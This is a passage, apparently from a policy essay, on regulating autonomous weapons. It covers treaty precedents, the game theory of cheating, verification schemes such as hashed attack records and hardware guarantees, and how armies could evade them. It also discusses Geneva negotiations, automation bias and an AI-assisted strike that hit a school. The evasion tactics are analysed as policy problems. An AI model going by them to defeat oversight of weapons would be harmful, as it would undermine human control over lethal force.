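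Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so proximity alone doesn't force a country out, though Norway's border is short and remote. Staying can also make it harder to operate with allies that have left. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, and its forces cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). That creates legal risks for Swedish soldiers serving with NATO's forward land forces.

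The reply that the need for mines was untested is persuasive, but it gives little reassurance that treaties will last. A government that fears invasion will leave a treaty if it believes the banned weapon might help. That belief may be wrong, but the government will not wait for an invasion to find out.

### Blinding lasers

The conference that stalled on mines in the autumn of 1995 did adopt, by consensus, a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. No army had to change how it fought, because none had used such weapons on any scale.

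States that joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons gave up one use of lasers and kept nearly all the others. Armies still use lasers to measure distances, mark targets for guided bombs, dazzle people temporarily and disable enemy cameras. High-energy lasers that burn through drones are also lawful. The protocol requires precautions against blinding people, but its ban does not cover blindness that a lawful laser causes incidentally.

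States that joined the protocol on blinding lasers lost little, because a soldier close enough to blind with a laser is usually close enough to shoot. The protocol's test, like the one China proposed for autonomous weapons, depends on what the designers intended. Norway's objection that intent is hard to prove would apply to lasers as well, yet states have kept to the protocol, probably because no army has wanted blinding lasers enough to exploit the wording. Nobody knows whether it would survive the kind of pressure that Finland and Poland felt after 2022.

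### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these don't explode on landing and later kill civilians, as mines do. Over a hundred states have joined a 2008 convention against cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, when other artillery shells were running short. Lithuania, the only one of the five countries above that had joined the convention, left it in March 2025.

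The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that find their own targets. It does not cover a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute, scan the ground for an armoured vehicle and fire at it without a human approving the shot. Negotiators who wanted to protect civilians deliberately exempted such a weapon because it targets vehicles and leaves few duds. A blanket ban on autonomous weapons might forbid the shell, unless its crew had already identified the vehicles they were firing at.

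### Why some bans last

These bans differ in how useful the weapon was, whether armies had a substitute, how clearly the treaty separated lawful weapons from unlawful ones, and how much the weapon's effects horrified people. The ratings below are judgements, and three treaties are too few to prove a rule.

| Weapon | Military value | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Horror | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
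| Blinding lasers | Low | Good | Fair | Strong | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines | Disputed; higher on a threatened land border | Partial | Good | Strong | Held in most states; five left |
| Cluster munitions | High | Partial | Good, but technical | Fairly strong | One state left; major users never joined |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Uncertain, probably rising | Good with a radio link or cable, poor without | Good on paper | Strong, but abstract | |
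| Autonomous weapons aimed at objects | High | Poor against fast missiles | Poor | Weak | |

Finland joined the mine ban in 2012 and decided to leave in 2025 because its view of Russia and of the mine's usefulness had changed. The definition of an anti-personnel mine and the injuries it causes were the same throughout. Horror at a weapon and a clear definition of it probably help to bring states into a treaty, but they may not keep a government in once it feels threatened.

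A rule for weapons aimed at people could be nearly as simple as the one for mines. It would forbid any machine to attack because its sensors have detected a person. Piloted drones are good substitutes as long as the pilot can see the target. How much horror autonomous weapons provoke is harder to judge. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost their legs, but a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. People are disturbed by the lack of a human decision, which a photograph can't show.

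The military value of these weapons is the greatest threat to a ban. That value is still mostly unproven, so states would give up little by banning them now, just as they gave up little by banning blinding lasers in 1995. But if cheap autonomous drones can stop infantry when jamming has grounded the piloted ones, countries that border a large hostile army will want them for the same reasons that Finland and Poland wanted mines. A ban would probably last about as well as the Ottawa Convention has, with most members keeping to it and some of the most exposed ones leaving.

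A ban on weapons aimed at objects would start in a much worse position. Few people are horrified when a ship's gun destroys a missile, and a crew facing several fast missiles at once has no good substitute for automatic fire. The line between banned and permitted weapons is also blurred for drones whose autonomy can be switched on and off. Finland left a treaty to regain a weapon that will cost it about €100 each and whose value its officers still dispute. States with navies would have far stronger reasons to leave a treaty that took away their ships' missile defences, and most would never join it.

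## Rivals who do not comply and how a rule could be checked

Finland and Poland left the landmine ban because of a neighbour that had never joined it, and many opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons expect the same problem. In *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017), Thomas Callender of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wrote that a ban would be "symbolic at best" because lawful nations would stop developing the weapons while rogue states and armed groups carried on. Nasu and Korpela add in their Council on Foreign Relations article that a treaty does not bind states outside it, and that many of the states investing heavily in the technology are unlikely to join.

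They may well be right about who would join. Most countries at the November 2026 conference supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Negotiators can write a treaty so that it takes effect only once certain countries have ratified it, which protects members from a rival that stays out. But such a treaty may never take effect, and the 1996 nuclear test ban still hasn't. Armed groups would ignore any treaty, but an army can shoot down a militia's drones without using drones that hunt people. The remaining problem is a rival that signs the treaty and then cheats.

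### When building pays whatever the rival does

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a type of autonomous weapon. The table shows how A ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under different assumptions about how useful the weapon is. B's rankings mirror A's.

| Outcome | Large advantage from building alone | Small advantage | More harm than good to its owner |
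|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A builds | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B builds | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the advantage is large, A should build regardless of what B does. Building moves A from 3 to 4 if B abstains, and from 1 to 2 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Callender's argument is strongest here, because neither side would keep a mere promise. But both would be better off with a promise they could check and enforce, so the argument counts only against unenforceable bans.

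If the advantage is small, A should do whatever it expects B to do. Neither state wants to cheat, but either might build the weapon out of fear that the other is building it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives such mistrust as a reason for verification, since states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't be sure others will limit theirs.

If a weapon does its owner more harm than good, a state should abstain even if its rival builds it. President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. According to Stuart Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon had become convinced that they would ultimately reduce American security. Scientists had warned the previous president that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and secretly expanded its own programme,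 but the United States did not return to biological weapons.

Detection can deter cheating even when the advantage is large. Suppose the numbers in the "large advantage" column are quantities instead of ranks, and there is a probability *p* that B discovers A's cheating and builds the weapon too before A gains anything. A then gets 2 instead of 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. Abstaining is worth 3, so A does better by cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50%. If building alone were worth 10, only a chance above 87.5% would deter A. If it were worth 3.2, about 17% would be enough.

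But retaliation takes time. Over ten years, A would collect 30 by abstaining. If B needs two years to notice and catch up, A collects 4 in each of those years and 2 in each of the other eight, or 24 in all. If B needs six years, A collects 32 and does better by cheating. A also does better by cheating if it plans to win a war in the second year and cares little about the years after. Arms control specialists call this danger breakout, meaning a return to banned weapons too fast for the rival to answer.

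### An advantage for one side and a capability for both

Estimates of what a ban would give up often describe the benefit of having a weapon the enemy lacks. Suppose armies A and B each lose 100 trucks a month to the other's piloted drones. If only A gets drones that find trucks by themselves, and they double its hits, B loses 200 trucks a month and A still loses 100. If both armies get them, both lose 200. A has then gained nothing relative to B, and its drivers are in twice as much danger as before.

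A state that accepts a ban gives up a one-sided advantage only if it could have kept its rival from getting the weapon too. Otherwise, a ban that both sides obey spares each of them the extra losses they would suffer if both had the weapon. Compliance matters so much because a state that gives up the weapon while its rival keeps it is much worse off.

The two sides rarely benefit equally, though. An army short of soldiers may gain more from autonomous drones than a larger enemy would, so a ban could favour the larger army even if both sides obeyed it. By contrast, two rival navies are both safer if their ships can shoot down incoming missiles, so a ban on automatic fire would leave both worse off even if neither cheated.

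### Why inspecting a drone is not enough

A treaty against all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can see gun mounts, bomb bays and the lack of a cockpit. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when the physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and he did not expect those countries to give them up soon. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons would still allow remotely piloted drones, and Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that converting some of these to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

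Reading the software would not solve the problem, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. Turkey has put on record that nothing in the September 2026 report requires states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Altmann notes that an American government commission on AI concluded arms control for such weapons was "currently technically unverifiable".

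In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say that AI has no test comparable to the one used to check compliance with the 1987 INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and experts told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but that a computation leaves no physical trace of whether it was permitted.

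The political record is discouraging too. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some agreements have held without inspections, including the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. But those weapons offer little military advantage, so states had little reason to cheat.

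### Sealed records of each attack

Nobody can establish in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a human ordered each attack. The console would record what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this recording.

A computer would also convert the recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of it. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code, so the code reveals no military secrets. A sealed device of published design, called a "glass box", would store the code with the time of the command. A second glass box on the drone would store the same code with the time the weapon fired. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect the codes. Months later, they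 would ask for the recordings of certain attacks and compute the codes again.

If the codes match, nobody has edited the recording since the glass box stored its code. The times also show whether the command came before the shot. A command at 14:03:10 could have caused a shot at 14:03:12, but not one at 14:03:08.

Random checks would catch habitual violations. If 1% of an army's recorded attacks lacked a valid human command, a check of 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%. A cheating army would more likely leave its autonomous attacks out of the records, so inspectors would also need reports from other sources. Someone who filmed a strike could supply the time and place, and the army would then have to produce a matching record.

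A hash does not prove that the original recording was genuine, and hands on the controls do not show whether the operator considered the target or simply approved what the software suggested. Drones that explode on impact also destroy their glass box. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack. But a jammed drone could lose track of the truck its operator chose and hit a different one without the station receiving a record of it.

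Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large aircraft but less so for a $500 drone. He also acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study possible ways to cheat.

### Inspections of bases and tests

Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which an army could hardly hide. Altmann wants treaty members to declare their types of uncrewed weapon and to admit observers to bases and manoeuvres. Observers might notice, for example, that 500 drones were attacking separate targets with only ten operators present. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members request surprise inspections of a state they suspect.

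*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which is mainly about data centres, finds that satellites and other national means of remote surveillance are poor at detecting violations in software. On-site inspections give more assurance but need the host country's consent.

Even observers at a test could be misled, because a trial of terminal guidance may look just like a trial of a drone that picks its own target. An army can also test partly by computer simulation, or in a war, out of observers' sight, as Russia appears to have done with the V2U.

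*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, so that the next check would reveal any later change. The check could miss an unapproved update that an army had already removed, and it would not cover drones that the army had never registered.

### Limits built into hardware

AI chips could also enforce the rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores adding a tamper-resistant processor to these chips. States could use it to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. An army could stop providing this proof at any time, which would alert its rival but not prevent an attack. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind.

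A stricter version would prevent the drone from attacking without a human involved. Aarne and Petrie call this "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn legal commitments into rules that a chip can check, and stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out. Aarne and Petrie also focus on the most powerful chips, but the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a cheap commercial computer.

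Fujimoto and Benz suggest research into limiting the computing power of military AI. Such a limit might work for large models that plan operations, but it would not stop small drones, which need little computing power.

Simple physical limits are much easier to check. Russell and others discussed a minimum weight in 2019, which inspectors could enforce by weighing a drone, without learning anything about its software. However, the limit would not affect larger drones that hunt people.

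### Evidence from wreckage

Armies lose drones in enormous numbers, and their enemies can take the remains apart. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher at King's College London, argues that finding a drone could not receive commands is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He also thinks a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably could not operate autonomously. The chip test would fail for older designs such as the Harpy, which predates such chips.

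A weapon's behaviour in battle can also suggest that no human was controlling it, as when it reacts faster than any human could or when a swarm far too large for its operators to direct adapts to events. But a drone with no receiver may have followed a programmed route rather than chosen its own targets. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had better evidence because they could read the drone's code. A more careful army would encrypt the computer, fit a charge to destroy it, or add a cheap receiver that nobody used.

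Wreckage reveals nothing about weapons still in storage, and the investigators often work for the victim's side. But large violations are much easier to detect than small ones. If one drone in 100 lands intact, an army that uses 10,000 banned drones a month leaves its enemy about 100 to examine, while an army that uses 50 may leave none.

Together, these checks would probably expose large-scale use within months, but they could easily miss a hidden software option before anyone used it. The risk of exposure might deter a state that fears retaliation and a long arms race, but it would not deter one that expects to win quickly by surprise.

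States could begin verification before they have a treaty or a complete system. Altmann suggests that armies voluntarily keep sealed records, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing.

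### Whether limits are easier to check than a ban

Limits on delegation would usually be harder to check than a blanket ban. Under a blanket ban, a drone that had no receiver and carried software for finding vehicles on its own would be illegal. If the rules allowed machines to select tanks but not people, investigators would also need to know which targets the software was set to select. Limits on time and area would be hard to check too, because a drone ordered to search for ten minutes may be identical to one ordered to search all day. Limits would also be easier to break out of than a ban, because an army could openly develop, test and buy drones that hunt tanks, then load software that recognises people.

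Sealed records could cover some of these limits. The United Nations draft of December 2025 mentions restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Operators could enter all of these before launch and seal them with a hash. But the draft contains no outside verification and leaves legal reviews and incident investigations to each state.

On the other hand, states would have less reason to break such limits, because they could keep their ships' missile defences and their radar-hunting drones. If keeping these weapons raises the value of mutual compliance in the earlier calculation from 3 to 3.5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50% to 25%. Limits that allow the weapons states value most could therefore survive with weaker checks than a blanket ban needs.

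A rule against machines selecting people as targets is probably the easiest of these limits to investigate. If drones with no receiver repeatedly hit lone soldiers far from any vehicle, the army that sent them could not plausibly claim that the drones were programmed to target tanks.

### Countermeasures as insurance

A state that obeys the rules can still prepare for a rival that doesn't. The December 2025 draft would have let states keep or acquire unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but only in the minimum quantity necessary. In September 2026 the Chair removed a paragraph, probably this provision, which Austria's delegate described in the United Nations transcript as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Some states objected to the word "shall", and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He said the matter might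 return in negotiations on an instrument.

The right to develop countermeasures matters because jamming the radio link would not stop a cheating rival's autonomous drones. An army would need guns, interceptors, nets and decoys, and something realistic to test them against. If these defences stopped 80% of 1,000 drones, only 200 would get through. The rival would then gain much less from being the only side to build them, perhaps so little that it would prefer to comply.

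A ban that did not exempt automatic defences would take away some of this protection, because states that obeyed it would have to approve each shot while a cheater's swarm attacked them.

The exception for countermeasures also carries a risk. Expanding a small stock of banned mines requires a factory to make more, but a team can copy software from one test drone onto thousands of lawful ones. This makes breakout easier, but it also makes retaliation quicker. Finland has to wait years for its new mines, while a state with plenty of piloted drones and tested software in reserve might respond to a cheater within weeks. However, its rival could easily mistake that reserve for preparations to cheat.

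## How limits on delegation work

A limit on delegation lets an army keep a weapon but restricts what it may do without a human decision. Navies already apply such limits when they set a close-in gun to fire only at missiles. A treaty could make these limits compulsory and ban weapons that would be unacceptable even with them.

### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC has the most developed version of this two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, and limit the area, duration and scale of their use. When the Geneva conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate for a binding treaty, the ICRC again urged states to combine prohibitions with restrictions, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

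A weapon might be unpredictable because its software keeps learning after launch, or because nobody has tested it in the kind of place where it will be used. A commander who doesn't know what it will attack cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Choosing the time and area carefully would not solve this unless no civilians were there.

The ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on moral objections and partly on the ICRC's expectation that if armies develop them, police forces and armed groups may use them too, including for crime and terrorism.

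The restriction to military objectives by nature confines machines to targets about which a commander's earlier judgement is likely to stay correct. Under the law of war, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature and will probably still be a lawful target hours after the weapon is launched. A mountain pass may become a target because of its location, a hotel because an army intends to make it a headquarters, and a bus because soldiers are riding in it. The ICRC points out that the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Its outline is the same in both cases, so a machine that looks for buses cannot detect the change.

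This limit could still allow a drone to attack a tank whose crew is surrendering, and it would stop drones from selecting supply trucks on their own.

### What each limit does to the risk of a wrong attack

Suppose a commander sends a group of radar-hunting munitions over 50 square kilometres of coast. Civilian boats and harbours there have two radars per square kilometre that resemble the enemy's, and the software mistakes 1% of these for targets. If there are enough munitions to attack everything the software selects, the expected number of wrong attacks is roughly:

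lookalike objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentifying each

The expected number of wrong attacks is therefore 2 × 50 × 0.01, or one. If the commander cuts the area from 50 square kilometres to 5, the expected number falls to 0.1. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from about 63% to about 10%.

| Search | Lookalikes per km² | Area | Chance of misidentifying each | Expected wrong attacks |
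|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, large area | 2 | 50 km² | 1% | 1 |
| Radars, small area | 2 | 5 km² | 1% | 0.1 |
| Radars, better software | 2 | 50 km² | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Radars, emptier coast | 0.2 | 50 km² | 1% | 0.1 |
| Military trucks, small area | 40 | 5 km² | 5% | 10 |

All these inputs are invented, but they illustrate why the type of target matters so much. Civilian trucks are common and look like military ones, so a weapon that targets trucks makes many mistakes even when it searches a small area.

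The length of a search matters because more boats can enter the area while it lasts. If ten more boats with similar radars enter the large area every hour, a one-hour search exposes 110 such boats to the munitions and a ten-hour search exposes 200. The expected number of wrong attacks rises from 1.1 to 2.

However, a smaller area is less of a safeguard than the table suggests. An army that still wants to destroy every radar on the coast could search ten small areas one after another, and the ten missions together would produce the same one wrong attack on average. The limit helps if the commander chooses the area well. Suppose the coast has five enemy radars, and reconnaissance places four of them within one patch of 5 square kilometres. Searching the whole coast would destroy all five radars and cause one wrong attack on average, while searching only the patch would destroy four and cause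 0.1. The gain comes from the reconnaissance, which the army must do first because of the limit.

A cap on the number of attacks protects against a different danger, that the army has underestimated the error rate. If its tests left out a common type of boat radar and the true rate is 20%, the munitions would be expected to make 20 wrong attacks over the large area instead of one. If they must stop after three attacks and wait for fresh approval, they can make at most three mistakes before stopping.

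### The control measures in the Geneva drafts

The United Nations draft of December 2025 contained most of these limits. It said that states "should" ensure human judgement and control through a list of measures, which diplomats revised until the group adopted its report in September 2026. The table traces the main provisions through those revisions. In the table, "the Chair's text" means the wording that delegates debated in the last week.

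| December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Kept, among the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept as "control and human judgment" |
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and regard for ethics | Ethics removed |
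| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements missing from the Chair's text; the other three still in it |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without a human | Kept |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Ability to deactivate still in the July draft |
| Use only against "military objects" | Removed by July |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Kept, according to each state's own obligations |

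The restriction to "military objects" was already looser than the ICRC's phrase, since a bus full of soldiers might count as a military object. That restriction was then removed, and there was no ban on targeting people, so the ICRC complained in August that the text did little to address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The ICRC wanted an instrument to do more than restate existing law.

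The July draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December list had not. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised this requirement. A weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if they can find out why. Human Rights Watch later noted that none of these words remained in the final report after American and Russian diplomats pressed for changes.

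These deletions move the burden from the manufacturer to the commander. Commanders still may not use a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate, but the report no longer calls for manufacturers to build weapons whose behaviour is easy to anticipate. If a weapon then attacks the wrong radar, the army may have no record showing why.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relayed a Washington Post investigation, reports that the negotiators also removed a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Taken literally, that provision would have required a human in the loop for every attack, so no ship could have relied on automatic fire against a salvo of missiles. That was a reason to narrow the provision, but missile defence did not require deleting it.

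### Whether the measures are requirements or options

The remaining measures set no numerical limits. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the meeting that they specify no maximum area or time, and argued that such general terms are already a minimum. In the ICRC's view, all of the measures should apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Israel instead saw them as practical tools that a state might use where appropriate, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations.

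Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. The Chair responded with an introductory sentence that left open whether the measures were required. Norway called it clever because it described them as neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan could also accept it. This wording allowed the list to pass, but it also allows a state to accept the report and still let a munition search a whole province for a week, limited only by existing law.

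States also disagreed about what a commander must be able to do after launch. Ireland wanted humans to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, and that constant control contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway did not think the words required constant control. It said that if the law calls for a new judgement because circumstances have changed, the commander must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that time.

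Norway's reading fits both cases better than Singapore feared. Hardly anything can change in the few seconds an interceptor takes to reach a missile. But suppose radar-hunting munitions have been circling an area for an hour when a hospital ship sails in. Its navigation radar resembles the target profile, and the commander learns that it has arrived. Norway's reading implies that the commander should have kept a way to call the munitions back, while Israel's implies that judgement exercised through design, planning and activation may be enough.

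Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care and capacity. A commander can plan an attack with great care and still have no way to stop it. If the rule requires only care, that commander has complied, whatever the weapon then does.

Delegates also argued over word order. The phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", which Israel preferred because the older version might suggest continuous supervision. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine controlling itself. The United Kingdom supported the change because armies also exercise control through testing, technical limits and rules about who may use a weapon. Armies do use those controls, but they work only if the tests resemble the battlefield. According to the United Nations transcript of the last recorded session, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase created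 no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

### The American standard

The United States already has a policy of this general kind. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who use them must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The weapons must also have performed reliably in realistic tests.

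Under the directive, a weapon should complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it should stop or request operator input. A semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link may not choose targets that no operator selected.

Unlike the ICRC's proposal, the policy lets the commander set every bound and rules out no class of target. In the example above, a search of 5 square kilometres and one of 50 could both count as appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 version missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 directive. The vagueness is deliberate, but it means an outsider can hardly ever show that an army has broken the standard.

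Just Security gives an example of this problem. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, but by the time a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it, or who would be responsible for a mistake. Under the ICRC's proposal, the drones could still attack the tanks as long as the search stayed within its set area and time, because tanks are military by nature.

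The directive is being revised because of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which also ordered yearly reviews. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, IANS reported, so the 2023 text is the latest available for comparison. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. The reliability requirement makes the American position in Geneva look odd, because the United States had helped to delete the word "reliable" from a non-binding text about the same weapons.

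An army's own rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. The auditors asked about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo separate from the directive. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said the requirements for their projects did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

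Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Still, a commander can set sensible bounds only if somebody has measured how the weapon behaves, and an army that stops monitoring a system will not notice when its error rate rises.

### One decision that the United States and China reserved for humans

A limit on delegation can also cover a single decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House.

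This limit needs no definition of an autonomous weapon and no list of permitted targets. It covers one decision, which only a handful of people in each country could make anyway. Both governments gave up very little by accepting it, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Inspectors could not verify compliance, but neither side has much reason to cheat.

The statement leaves out everything that comes before the decision. If software reported incoming missiles, recommended a response and left a president a few minutes to agree, a human would still have made the decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in a joint 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision, which would cover the warning as well as the order.

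The Lima statement is a better model for rules about escalation than for rules about drones. Rivals could reserve other rare and grave decisions for humans in the same way, such as firing back across a border. Battlefield targeting involves thousands of decisions a day, and the details of area, time and target matter more there than a general principle. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says that, according to the United States, Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at their meetings in November 2026.

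### When approval becomes a formality

A person who must approve each attack, which is how many people think of human control, may simply agree with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking the evidence. The December draft asked states to prevent or reduce it "as much as possible", without suggesting how.

For their 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer that usually, but not always, warned them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to give a warning, these students noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other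 instruments contradicted it and they knew those instruments were accurate.

Professionals also rely too much on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested airline pilots in a simulator the year before. A message reported an engine fire that none of the other indicators confirmed, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Some later remembered seeing confirmation that had never appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked more often and made fewer mistakes, which suggests that clear responsibility can help. But the experimenters' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

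*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to the one at issue here. Volunteers saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then had to say which marking one of the images had carried, and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their answers most of the time. About 70% of their first answers were correct, but only about half of their final ones were. The volunteers were not soldiers, and the task was deliberately confusing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a military headquarters. Real targeting software would also be right much more often than chance, which makes deferring to it more reasonable and its mistakes harder to catch.

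Knowledge of AI seems to help people judge when to rely on it, though not steadily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore lead operators to rely on it too much.

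In the earlier calculation, the expected number of wrong attacks by the radar-hunting munitions over the large area was one. If an operator had to approve every target and caught 90% of the mistakes, that number would fall to 0.1, the same as with the smaller area. If the operator accepted 65% of the mistakes, as the students did, it would fall only to 0.65. A limit on area works even when nobody is paying attention, so requiring approval alone would be a poor substitute for it.

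Lack of time makes the problem worse. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the help of software. If 20 people split the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to recognize a tank, but hardly enough to find out who lives nearby.

Armies could measure how often officers catch mistaken target recommendations. Airport security managers add fake weapons to X-ray images to test whether staff notice them. An army could likewise add known mistakes to a list of recommended targets, block any firing at them, and count how many its officers approve. If they approve 13 out of 20, the commander knows they need more time or better information. None of the measures in the December draft required such a test.

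### The school in Minab

The United States used AI to select targets in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, it struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that an Anthropic chatbot had helped identify nearly 1,000 of them. One American strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

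The causes are still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

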